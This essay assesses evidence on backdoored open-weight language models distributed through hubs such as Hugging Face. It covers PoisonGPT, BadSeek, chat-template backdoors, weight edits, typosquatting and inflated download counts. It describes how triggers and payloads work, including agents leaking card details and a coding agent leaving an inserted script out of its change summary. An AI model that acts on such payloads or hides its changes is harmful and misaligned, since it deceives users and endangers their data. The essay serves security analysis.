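# What uploaded backdoor demonstrations prove about the risk of downloading language models

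## What has to happen before a backdoored model harms anyone?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. These inputs, called the trigger, may be a phrase, a topic or a kind of task. The payload is what the attacker gets when the trigger occurs, such as a false answer, insecure code or a harmful command. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so a user who tries it for an afternoon will probably see nothing wrong. Since at least 2023, when the doctored model PoisonGPT appeared on a public download site, security researchers have built and uploaded such models and presented the result as proof that the supply of models is unsafe. A demonstration is a model or file that researchers deliberately compromise to show that an attack is possible. How much it proves depends on how much of the path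 from the attacker's computer to a victim it covers, including the way people share models.

### Open weights, hubs and names

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines, alter and republish. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in an open-weight model without breaking into anything.

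People mostly share such models on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download them. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) listed fifteen popular hubs as of July 2024. Hugging Face, the largest, had 752,269 models, the second largest had about 41,000, and Kaggle had fewer than 6,000. Hugging Face now reports over two million. Each model there is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history that holds the weights, the settings, a description and sometimes program code.

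Every Hugging Face repository has a two-part address, made up of a namespace and the repository's name, according to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*. In openai/privacy-filter, the namespace is openai, the account that published the model. Users can write only to their own namespace or to that of an organisation that has given them permission, so a stranger cannot put a file into openai. But a stranger can copy almost anything from it, because Hugging Face offers a single command that duplicates someone else's repository under the user's own account. The copy may have the same model name and description, in which case the namespace is the main way to tell the two apart.

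One way an attacker can get people to download a backdoored model is typosquatting, which means using a name close to a trusted one so that people confuse the two. In 2024 Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* described an organisation called facebook-llama that imitated Meta's namespace, meta-llama. Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge, but Protect AI, which sells a model scanner, pointed out that visitors easily overlook a missing badge and that a program fetching the model receives no information about the badge.

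Anyone can also register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse*. If the owner had transferred the account's models elsewhere before deleting it, Hugging Face forwards requests for the old address to the new one until someone registers the old name again. Software that still uses the old address then downloads whatever the new owner has put there. Saraf and Balassiano registered one such name, whose model Google's Vertex AI service still offered, and gained control of the environment in which the service ran it. Google has since begun scanning daily for orphaned models.

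### Where the harm can sit

An attacker can place the harm in the weights, in the chat template, or in code that runs when the user loads the model.

An attacker can put a backdoor in the weights by training the model further or by editing them directly. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters, or between five and six thousand numbers. The search took 332 seconds. The altered model then produced a fixed marker text when given the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next word matched the original's at every position checked. Eight prompts is a small test, and Tanveer claims only that the attack is feasible. The method worked less well on the much smaller GPT-2, where the altered model differed from the original by more than ninety times the limit Tanveer had set for a stealthy change.

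Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. A defender has to compare the file with a trusted copy or probe the model's behaviour, and both methods are crude so far. Tanveer's own scanner labelled four of five backdoored files as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all seventeen clean files as suspicious. Such edits may also be starting to require less skill. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, a 2026 study, had general-purpose language models make the edits from plain-English instructions. It assumes an attacker who can already change the weights before anyone distributes them, so it covers only how a backdoored model is built and none of the later steps.

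A language model only continues a sequence of text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that, for the model to hold a conversation, software must first turn the list of messages into one sequence, with markers that show which words came from the user, the model and the operator. The chat template does this conversion. Developers ship one with each chat model because different models expect different markers and perform much worse with the wrong ones. The template is a small program that runs every time someone sends the model a message, so an attacker can leave the weights alone and add a condition to the template that inserts a hidden instruction into the model's input whenever the trigger occurs.

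Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested template backdoors on eighteen models in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%; without it, accuracy moved by less than two percentage points. They used GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer, which packs weights, settings and template together. In April 2026 Hugging Face held about 1.8 million GGUF files in some 180,000 repositories. The original developers usually publish only full-size weights, and most of the GGUF files that people run come from redistributors, third parties who re-upload someone else's model in compressed or altered form. Downloading a GGUF model from a third party is therefore normal and not in itself a sign of carelessness. Because a template is readable text, anyone can compare it line by line with the original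 developer's version, although this would also flag changes that companies make for legitimate reasons.

Some model files can cause harm as soon as the user opens them, because their format lets them run program code. The best-known such format is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects and for years the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code, advises users to load files only from people they trust, and leaves the final check to them. A repository may also contain its own program files, which run if the user switches on an option to trust them. Zhao and colleagues class pickle and its close relatives as open to code injection, and they class GGUF and safetensors, which holds only numbers, as safe from it. According to *GGUF-SSTI*, an entry by the security company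 JFrog, the only publicly known exception for GGUF is in versions of the llama-cpp-python library older than 0.2.72, through which a malicious template could run code on the user's machine.

Malicious loading code is ordinary malware packaged with a model, not a backdoor in the sense used here. It needs no trigger and works even if the victim never reads the model's output. A backdoor in the weights or the template harms only people who go on to use the model. An attack through loading code requires fewer steps, so its success is weak evidence that a backdoor would have succeeded in its place.

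### The chain of events

For a backdoor in the weights or the template, seven things have to happen in order.

1. The attacker builds a model that works well enough to use and misbehaves on the trigger.
2. The attacker hosts it somewhere public, and the site leaves it up.
3. People notice it.
4. Some of them choose it over the genuine model, or over the many other models that do the same job.
5. They run it in real work, beyond a quick trial.
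6. The trigger occurs in that work.
7. The payload takes effect before anyone notices.

An attacker can expect to succeed at building a backdoored model and hosting it, because both steps are almost entirely under the attacker's control. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face, where the automatic security scans gave no warning, and then removed them. They had already reported the problem. Hugging Face replied that it did not count as a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

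From the third step on, the attack depends on other people's decisions. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides those involved into four groups: contributors, who make and upload models; administrators, who run the platforms and applications; consumers, who build with the models; and the users of what consumers build. Consumers choose the model, and users of the finished application may never learn which one it contains, so one developer's bad choice can reach thousands of people who have never visited a hub. The same developer's tests are also a chance to catch the backdoor before it reaches them.

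The attacker needs a trigger phrase common enough to come up in the victim's work but rare enough not to come up while the developer is still testing. Fogel and colleagues describe the aim as wording that the intended victims use naturally and others seldom do. Choosing such wording requires some knowledge of who will adopt the model.

A backdoor's payload can fail even when its trigger occurs. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents (programs in which a model acts through tools such as a mail account), Fogel and colleagues found that their template achieved the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of cases with two models and in 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. In most of its failures, Qwen3-8B either reasoned only about the user's task or used up its allowance of text before it finished reasoning, rather than recognising the attack and refusing. Tanveer adds that a model can write a well-formed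 request to delete a file, but the file is deleted only if the software around the model reads the request, authorises it and carries it out. The same backdoor could therefore be harmless in a chat window but serious in an agent with access to a company's servers.

### Counting the victims

Once the model is built and online, the remaining steps give a simple formula for the expected number of victims:

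V = N × c × r × t × e

Here N is the number of people who see the model, c is the share of them who choose it, r is the share of choosers who run it in real work, t is the share of those users whose work contains the trigger, and e is the share of that last group for whom the payload takes effect before anyone notices. Each share is conditional on all the earlier steps, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. However, each share must be measured in the group it describes. People who take a model from an unknown account may also test less than the average developer, in which case a survey of average developers would underestimate r and e.

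V counts people or organisations that adopt the model. Total harm is V multiplied by the number of users each adopter serves and by the damage to each user.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose 10,000 people see a model whose backdoor delivers its payload every time the trigger occurs, without anyone noticing.

| Step | Share (invented) | People left |
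|---|---|---|
| See the model | | 10,000 |
| Choose it | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Run it in real work | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Meet the trigger | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| Payload takes effect unnoticed | all | 0.5 |

The expected number of victims is 0.5, and if the 10,000 people act independently, the chance of at least one victim is about 39%. If one person in a hundred chose the model, ten times as many as before, the expected number would rise to 5. Ten times as many viewers would have the same effect. A backdoor whose payload takes effect only one time in ten would cut the original figure to 0.05, but no improvement to the backdoor can raise it, because e is already at its maximum of 1. The small factors, above all c, have the most room to grow. The total threat can also be large even if each upload does little harm, because copies are easy to make. A thousand such uploads, each with its own 10,000 viewers,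 would yield an expected 500 victims.

Feasibility is whether an attacker can build and host a model that misbehaves as intended. Exposure is how many users would be harmed, and how badly, if attackers tried. It depends on feasibility and on adoption, which means choosing a model for real work, not just downloading its files. A single working example can settle feasibility, but estimating exposure requires values for c and r, and most demonstrations take these as given. The victim in the threat model of Fogel and colleagues is a developer or organisation that downloads the altered file and assumes that its template is intact. This makes c equal to 1 by definition, and if the developer also puts the model to work, r is 1 too. Setting both to 1 in the invented example raises the expected number of victims from 0.5 to 5,000.

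That assumption is fine within the experiment, because researchers can study how a template changes a model's answers without studying how developers choose models. But it would be a mistake to treat the success rate among assumed victims as the success rate among people who use a hub. Zhao and colleagues likewise assume that users generally trust well-known hubs and popular contributors, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

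The value of c also depends on how the model reaches people, so it can't be measured once and reused. An unknown account offering another copy of a popular model has to persuade each user to choose it. An attacker who registers a lapsed namespace can reach software already set up to request models from that address. For those programs c is close to 1, and the number of victims depends mainly on how many such programs exist.

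## What did the uploaded demonstrations do, and what did they leave untested?

The PoisonGPT demonstration carried out the first two steps of the chain, and the remaining steps involved only an imagined victim. In July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how they had made the altered model. They worked at Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from. They took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first human in space.

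They made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for rewriting a single fact in a trained model. The user names a subject and a new fact about it, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the method adjusts the weights so that the model answers questions about the tower accordingly. Its answers about other subjects should stay the same.

Huynh and Hardouin checked whether the edit had damaged the rest of the model by running the original and altered versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark that measures how well a model recognises hateful language. The two differed by 0.1% in accuracy, and Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. That is fair for ToxiGen, but ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history or geography, and a model with dozens of false facts might score just as well on it. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-J's other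 knowledge was intact. A curious person could find this edit more easily than a benchmark could, because the trigger is a common quiz question.

### The misspelled account

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to a new Hugging Face account called EleuterAI, which is EleutherAI without the "h". They list this impersonation as an optional step for an attacker, but without it people would need some other reason to pick a model from an unknown account. They suggest that a state or a large organisation could spend enough to make a poisoned model good enough to top Hugging Face's leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They did not try this, and it would take much more work than editing one fact, since it means building one of the best open models of the day.

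In Huynh and Hardouin's example, a school that wants a chatbot to teach history reads about EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B and decides to use it. The school then downloads the poisoned copy, and a student asks about the moon. Huynh and Hardouin never explain how the school ended up at a different account. They say the false name is easy to defend against, because it works only if the user forgets a letter and because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. Hugging Face has since disabled the misspelled account, and the sample code in their article now fetches the model from Mithril Security's own account, so the example read literally has the school choose EleutherAI's model but download Mithril Security's.

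Vice reported in *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) that people downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Huynh, then Mithril's chief executive, told Vice he was fairly sure that the downloaders knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He called it "highly unlikely" that people had dropped the "h" by accident and started using the model unknowingly. He also doubted that anyone had put it into production, and he described the consequences as minor because the edit changed one fact in a model that was not very powerful.

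The forty or so downloads of PoisonGPT are a rough upper limit on N × c in the formula for expected victims, which is the number of people who saw the model and chose it. Huynh estimates that almost nobody chose it unknowingly. This is the only evidence about adoption from PoisonGPT, and Huynh had the most reason to report a higher number.

The small number doesn't show that typosquatting fails, either. Mithril's fake page had a notice saying that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, though the notice did not mention the false answer. A real attacker would leave out the notice, keep quiet about the attack, and probably copy a more popular model. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the removal doesn't show how long an unannounced copy would have lasted.

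Hugging Face objected to the deception. Its head of communications told Vice that intentionally deceptive content breaks the site's rules, but she conceded that the best available methods of examining models can miss important aspects of their behaviour. The poisoned model, *gpt-j-6B*, stayed on the site under the real name of its maker, Mithril Security. In September 2025 the company's Hugging Face page still listed it, with 9 downloads in the past month and 2 likes. In March 2026 the site still hosted the model's files and showed the word "Safe" beside a file of its weights. The site's scanners look for harmful code, not for false answers such as the model's claim about the moon landing.

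MITRE, a non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the case as an "exercise". In its record, which PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* reproduces, MITRE says only that unwitting users "could have" downloaded the model and built it into applications.

Another PromptRiskDB entry, *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, describes a case in which outsiders did make the decision an attacker needs. In August 2023, a security researcher known as threlfall_hax created organisation accounts on Hugging Face that impersonated real companies. Employees of a target company found the account, took it for their employer's, joined it and uploaded private models to it. The researcher could then read and replace those models, and re-uploaded one with a remote-control program inside. The employees did not know about the experiment, but they were looking for a place to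 put their own work, not for a model to download, and the harm came from loading code. The case is therefore a poor stand-in for a backdoored copy of a public model. It is also a single success, so it gives no share to use for c.

### A backdoor with a label on it

Shrivu Shankar, who publishes as sshh12, openly described his backdoored model, BadSeek, in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025). He wanted to show that a model's weights could themselves be dangerous. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was in the news at the time, and many people argued that such a model posed little risk if they ran it on their own machines, away from the company's servers.

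Shankar made BadSeek by altering only the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The trigger is a particular kind of system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before any user types. If the system prompt tells BadSeek to act as a web developer, the pages it writes include a line that loads a script from Shankar's website. If it is told to act as an email filter, it labels every message from Shankar's domain as safe, however suspicious the contents. The training used fewer than 100 example instructions and took 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

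Shankar supported his claim with a few examples and a live demo, but gave no success rate. In the discussion of his *Show HN* announcement, posted as sshh12, one visitor reported entering the prompts from Shankar's own article and getting a clean page. Another got the planted script, along with a remark that the model had included it "as per your requirement", though the visitor had set no such requirement. Shankar also admits that BadSeek will reveal its planted instructions to anyone who asks for its instructions, although he thinks an attacker could easily train that away. These visitors knew the model was backdoored, so we can't infer much from their experience about what an unsuspecting user would notice.

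Nobody could unknowingly download a backdoored model in BadSeek's case, as the imagined school does with PoisonGPT. Shankar published BadSeek under his own account, with "bad" in its name. He headed its page *Backdoored Model*, named the original model and printed about seventy pairs of ordinary and planted instructions. Hugging Face nevertheless marked every file in *badseek-v2* "Safe", including the four that hold the altered weights. The label is accurate about malicious code, but a visitor would be wrong to take it as a judgement on the model.

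The model still spread. In November 2025 its page showed 1,040 downloads in the previous month and three compressed versions. One redistributor, mradermacher, offered it as GGUF files in *badseek-v2-i1-GGUF*. Featherless, a commercial hosting service, lists it as *sshh12/badseek-v2* (2025) and warns customers that it is a research tool and not meant for general use. Most people who download something called BadSeek presumably want a backdoored model, but the download count doesn't show their reasons. The copies show that redistributors will spread a backdoored model without any effort by its maker, and users of each copy depend on the redistributor to pass on the warning.

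Shankar imagines that such a backdoor might do serious damage in an operation like Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. An intelligence agency, working with a large technology company or having infiltrated Hugging Face, replaces the weights of a popular model. A foreign adversary then adopts the model "through some means" and uses it inside a closed network. This scenario requires an attacker who controls a model that people already trust, which BadSeek does not test. Such an attacker would not need to persuade people to adopt the model, because it would already have users before the backdoor was planted.

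*I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), an unverified account on the discussion site Hacker News, describes one attempt to track a planted file beyond the download. Its author reports uploading training data that would teach a model to write insecure code, along with a marker that would show up in the output of any model trained on it. The dataset had 2,400 downloads in six months, but the author does not know whether anyone trained a model on it.

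### What a careful user would have seen

Some users inspect a file before they run it. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025) described how an attacker could get past one such check. Ariel Fogel modified the chat template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, so that the model inserted a malicious script when a user asked for a web page. It behaved as usual when asked for a joke or a general question. Fogel works at Pillar Security, which sells a product that flags altered templates.

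A GGUF repository often holds the same model at several levels of compression, each in its own file. Hugging Face displayed only the first file's template, so a repository's page could show a clean template while another file contained an altered one. When Hugging Face declined in June 2025 to treat altered templates as a vulnerability, it called this mismatch a matter of how its site displays templates. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs.

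Of all the demonstrations, Fogel's comes closest to the point when a person chooses a model to download. It shows that someone who reads the template on the website, and would reject an altered one, can still end up downloading an altered one. Fogel did not measure how many people read templates before they download a model. If hardly anyone does, the trick helps an attacker very little, because most users would have downloaded the altered file anyway. He also gave no success rate for the Phi-4-mini backdoor.

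Fogel thought the risk was uneven. He wrote that for many ordinary models, people rely on the template built into the software that runs them, such as the widely used programs llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. An altered template in the file would then never run. He considered models with special abilities, such as calling tools, more exposed because they often need their own template. Fogel and colleagues later tested their template backdoors in the same four programs and found that success rates differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is compatible with his earlier view because the backdoors work similarly in all four programs once the altered template is used, but nobody has reported how often ordinary users' settings cause it to be used. That share belongs in the formula as part of e.

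Fogel and colleagues also explain why Hugging Face's scans passed their uploaded models. The scans, which include tools from Protect AI and JFrog, look for threats such as known malware and unsafe loading code. They worked as intended, but none was designed to judge the text of a template. The researchers suggest a scanner that looks for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then insert instructions. Such a scanner would have caught their own files, though a more careful attacker could disguise the phrase.

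Fogel and colleagues removed the files to minimise harm and preserve their anonymity. This was responsible, but it meant the upload could test only the hub's defences. Testing whether strangers would adopt the model would have required leaving a working backdoor where they could find it.

### Trials on the researchers' own machines

The steps after adoption are easier to study, because researchers can take the victim's role. Fogel and colleagues tested each model with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger, on 500 questions per condition. The backdoor's false answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted his son to become, the backdoored model fluently answered a medical doctor, but the correct answer is a priest. The researchers also tried to make models insert an attacker's web address into their replies, which worked about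 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was in code.

The researchers then ran altered models in two widely used agents, without modifying the agents themselves. The first was browser-use, which operates a web browser on a person's behalf. They asked it to buy two items from a mock shop with an invented bank card. Before the agent filled in the checkout form, it sent the name, address and full card details to a server that the researchers controlled. It then completed the purchase normally. This happened in all four triggered trials, and in none of the three trials where the agent never reached the checkout. Four trials is a small sample. If the trials were independent, a true success rate as low as 47% would still produce four successes one time in twenty.

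This trial does establish one later step in its own case, that the trigger would appear in use. The trigger was the wording of the checkout form itself, so any purchase of this kind would set off the backdoor, and the attacker would not have to guess what a user might say.

The second agent, OpenHands, writes software. When asked to prepare a web application for release, it did the work but also added a line that loaded the researchers' script, and it left that line out of its summary of the changes. When someone opened the finished application, the script sent a login token for the developer's programming environment to the researchers. In this test, the researchers typed the triggering request themselves. They had picked an everyday phrase but did not count how often developers use it.

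In both trials they had also put the altered model in place. According to their notes on the shopping trial, the server read the altered template from a separate file on the same workstation. They used no hub, search page or download, and if the agent had had a user, that person would not have chosen the model.

Fogel and colleagues also ran Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker wants the agent to use a planted tool. With the backdoor triggered, Mistral-8B used the planted tool in 83% of cases. GPT-OSS-20B used it in about 34%, but also in 17% of cases with a clean template and no trigger, so about half of its failures would be expected without the backdoor. Of three defences the benchmark offers, only one helped Mistral-8B much. It cut the attack's success rate to 36%, but also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task. This is good evidence that common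 safeguards against hostile text will not protect someone who is already running such a model.

AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, ran the cleanest test of the backdoor itself. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, trained the same hidden behaviour into five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models were trained to repair a security flaw in most code and do nothing else. In code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, they were trained to repair the flaw and also add a line that prints the word "Hacked". The kernel code itself was the trigger, so no special phrase was needed. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30.

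Patrik Mada then gave every model the same 941 test prompts. All five models added the line on every one of the 613 prompts about the Linux kernel. None added it on the other 328, which included other operating systems written in the same programming language. They also repaired the flaw correctly in every case. If the prompts were independent, zero in 328 means the true rate of adding the line outside the kernel is probably below about 0.9%, and a user who tried such a model on other software would almost certainly see nothing odd.

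The percentages come from a narrow test. All 941 prompts asked the models to fix a security flaw, in the same format as the training data, so they do not show what the models would do in ordinary conversation or on other programming tasks. Of the 613 kernel prompts, 463 came from only four files that Mada had held back from training, so they are less independent than 463 prompts from separate files would be. The two examples he prints are six-line functions, whereas a programmer at work would often give the model much more code.

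Mada's payload was also harmless by design, and he calls it a toy. A line that prints "Hacked" is about the easiest insertion for a human reviewer to spot. He expects that a reviewer who only checks whether the flaw is gone would approve the change, but he did not test this with any reviewers. A working security hole would be harder to spot, but it would probably also be harder for the model to write correctly each time, and the perfect score is not evidence that it could.

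Mada does not mention uploading any of the five models. He describes uploading as something that others could do just as easily. On adoption, he states that teams are increasingly downloading open-weight models and that 84% of professional developers use AI coding tools every day. That figure covers AI coding tools in general, so it is weak evidence of how many developers run an altered model from a stranger's account.

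Mada writes that the planting of backdoored models "has already happened in the wild" and gives the example of PoisonGPT, which he says looked just like the real model. PoisonGPT's page carried a notice that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, MITRE lists it as an exercise, and Huynh doubted that anyone had used it unknowingly. A reader who knew of PoisonGPT only from Mada's article would mistake the demonstration for an attack.

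### Which steps each demonstration covered

The table shows which steps in the chain of events were tested, assumed or skipped in each of the five demonstrations. "Tested" means the researchers carried out or observed the step, if only in a few examples. "Assumed" means their argument needs the step to happen, but they did not measure it. "Skipped" means they left it out. The last step has two rows, one for producing the payload and one for escaping notice. PoisonGPT's downloads do not count as a test of whether people would choose it, because Huynh believed the downloaders knew what it was.

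| Step | PoisonGPT, 2023 | BadSeek, 2025 | Phi-4-mini template, 2025 | Chat-template study, 2026 | AISLE's five models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a model that works and misbehaves | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Host it in public | Tested | Tested, with a label | Tested | Tested, then removed | Skipped |
| People notice it | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
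| They choose it | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| They run it in real work | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| The trigger occurs | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Tested in the shopping trial, otherwise assumed | Assumed |
| The payload appears | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested, with a harmless line |
| The victim does not notice | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

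## How much do download counts say about adoption?

None of the demonstrations measured how many strangers would choose a backdoored model and use it. Writers who want a figure for the risk therefore tend to use the download count that Hugging Face displays for every model. Because this is a count of requests for files, nobody can tell from it how many people made the requests or what they did with the files.

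### What Hugging Face counts

A model repository can hold dozens of files, so counting every file fetched would count one user many times. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site instead counts requests for certain files, which it calls query files. For most models the query file is config.json, a small text file of settings, but some software libraries use a different rule.

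Every request for a query file counts as a download, including HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without fetching it. Programs often send one to check whether the copy they already have is up to date. A chatbot that makes this check whenever it restarts can keep adding to the count for months after its owner downloaded the model once.

Hugging Face has a separate rule for GGUF files, counting every file downloaded because each one is self-contained. A user who copies a whole repository containing eight compressed versions of a model therefore adds eight downloads. The company accepts this because most people download only one file.

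Hugging Face also doesn't merge repeated requests for a model from the same person. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes logs that would make this possible, because they give each request a scrambled user or address code. The logs also record whether each request was a HEAD request. But Hugging Face sells them only as an add-on to its most expensive plan, and only to the organisation that published the model, so an outside researcher can't get them for somebody else's upload.

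Hugging Face uses a stricter rule to count dataset downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes counts as a single download. This prevents a dataset split into many files from being counted several times, but an automated job that fetches the same dataset every hour still adds 24 downloads a day.

Many software projects run their tests automatically after every change, and each run may download a small model again. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of about 1,500 leading open models, warn that such tests, along with bots and repeated fetching, inflate download totals, particularly for small models. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six rival developers combined.

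Sites that mirror Hugging Face's models, redistributors who compress them, and researchers who scan them for malware also have to request the files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan in November 2026 covered all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. A scan that requests the query files raises the download counts of the models it checks.

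Other downloaders are simply curious, as most of BadSeek's presumably were.

### Errors in the other direction

A count can also be too low. If a repository has no query file, or a user's software fetches only the weights, the count misses real downloads, as one contributor to Hugging Face's forum explains in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. Lambert and Brand add that a company may download a model once, keep its own copy and serve many customers from it. A backdoor could do the most damage through this kind of adopter, which may appear in the count as a single download.

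Even a model's all-time download count can fall. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a forum post from June 2026, reports that the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4% in five days, from about 6.7 million to 6.0 million. A Hugging Face employee replied that the issue was known and the team was working on it. Nobody in the thread established the cause.

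Lambert and Brand nevertheless defend download counts as a guide to broad trends. They find that the counts correlate strongly with other evidence of use, including the amount of text that models process on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for its customers. Chinese models overtook American ones on both measures in the summer of 2025. This agreement is a good reason to trust download counts for comparing countries or following a large family of models over time.

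The agreement between download counts and OpenRouter usage is a much weaker reason to trust the counts for a single upload. That agreement concerns well-known models with millions of downloads, and it doesn't show how many people use an unknown account's week-old copy. Even among famous developers the two measures can disagree. Qwen has by far the most downloads, but DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, whose customers may prefer larger models than people who download their own.

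*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, acknowledges that download counts mix requests by users with automated ones. It repeated its analysis without the most popular 1% of its 66,909 models, and the results changed little. This shows that a few very popular models did not drive the findings, but the counts for the other 99% still include automated requests.

### 244,000 downloads in 18 hours

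In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Attackers then published a fake version at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, an address similar to the real one, openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found that the copy carried malware. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), is the main source for what happened.

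The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. They changed the instructions to tell users to copy the repository to their own machine and run a file from it. That file first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader, then quietly downloaded and ran a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

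The theft worked only on Windows, and on Linux and macOS the hidden command failed without a message. The final program also checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use to study malware. Downloading the files did no harm by itself, so the victims were the people who followed the instructions on a real Windows computer.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer judged the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate.

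HiddenLayer's published evidence concerns the likes, which came from 667 accounts. Of these, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Ten fitted neither pattern, so 98.5% of the likes came from accounts whose names look machine-made. Some of the suspect accounts also followed anthfu, an account that had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious loader on 24 April.

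HiddenLayer did not report how common such names are among people who like ordinary models, which would have strengthened the comparison. It also published no breakdown of the downloads. The reasons to think they were fake are that they accumulated quickly, that they came alongside the suspicious likes, and that downloads are easy to create because Hugging Face counts every request. I would be surprised if most of them were real, but nobody outside Hugging Face can check.

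### From downloads to infected computers

Infosecurity Magazine repeated HiddenLayer's judgement that the attackers had inflated the download figures, and The Hacker News (2026) also reported the suspicion. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* said that some of the downloads probably came from the attackers' own automation and not from victims.

Some reports treated download requests as infected computers. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, wrote that criminals had distributed the malware "to more than 240,000 computers". CipherWatch went further in *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026), claiming that an estimated 244,000 users had executed the malicious file. Neither claim follows from the findings of HiddenLayer, which had called the downloads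 "likely artificially inflated" in its first notice, on the day it found the malware.

HiddenLayer gave no number of victims, and Punto Informatico's *Privacy Filter su Hugging Face, ma è la versione infetta* reported that the exact number was unknown. The attackers are best placed to know, because the malware sent what it stole to their own server. The number could still be substantial, since first place in the trending list put the fake in front of real visitors when many of them would have been looking for OpenAI's new model. The attackers probably used false downloads to raise the number of people who saw the model, which is N in the formula for expected victims.

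In another case, researchers did see some of the affected machines. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found a group of fake models that secretly mined cryptocurrency on their victims' computers. The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October 2026, but Pluto's researchers warned that this was not the number of infected servers. They saw nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later.

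The count of nine machines is a minimum, because the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, some of which may have come from other machines. The remaining downloads weren't necessarily harmless just because some were automated, since an automated job that loads such a model with permission to run its code is also compromised. But a single compromised job that loads the model every night for a month accounts for about thirty downloads.

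### The poisoned dataset

The anonymous post *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* is harder to assess. The original page is gone, but the text survives on a mirror. *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* describes mixing 50 backdoored code samples with 1,000 clean ones and reports 2,400 downloads between October 2025 and March 2026, with a peak of 720 in January. According to the post, Hugging Face removed the dataset after a report in April, so outsiders can no longer inspect it. No independent source confirms any of these claims.

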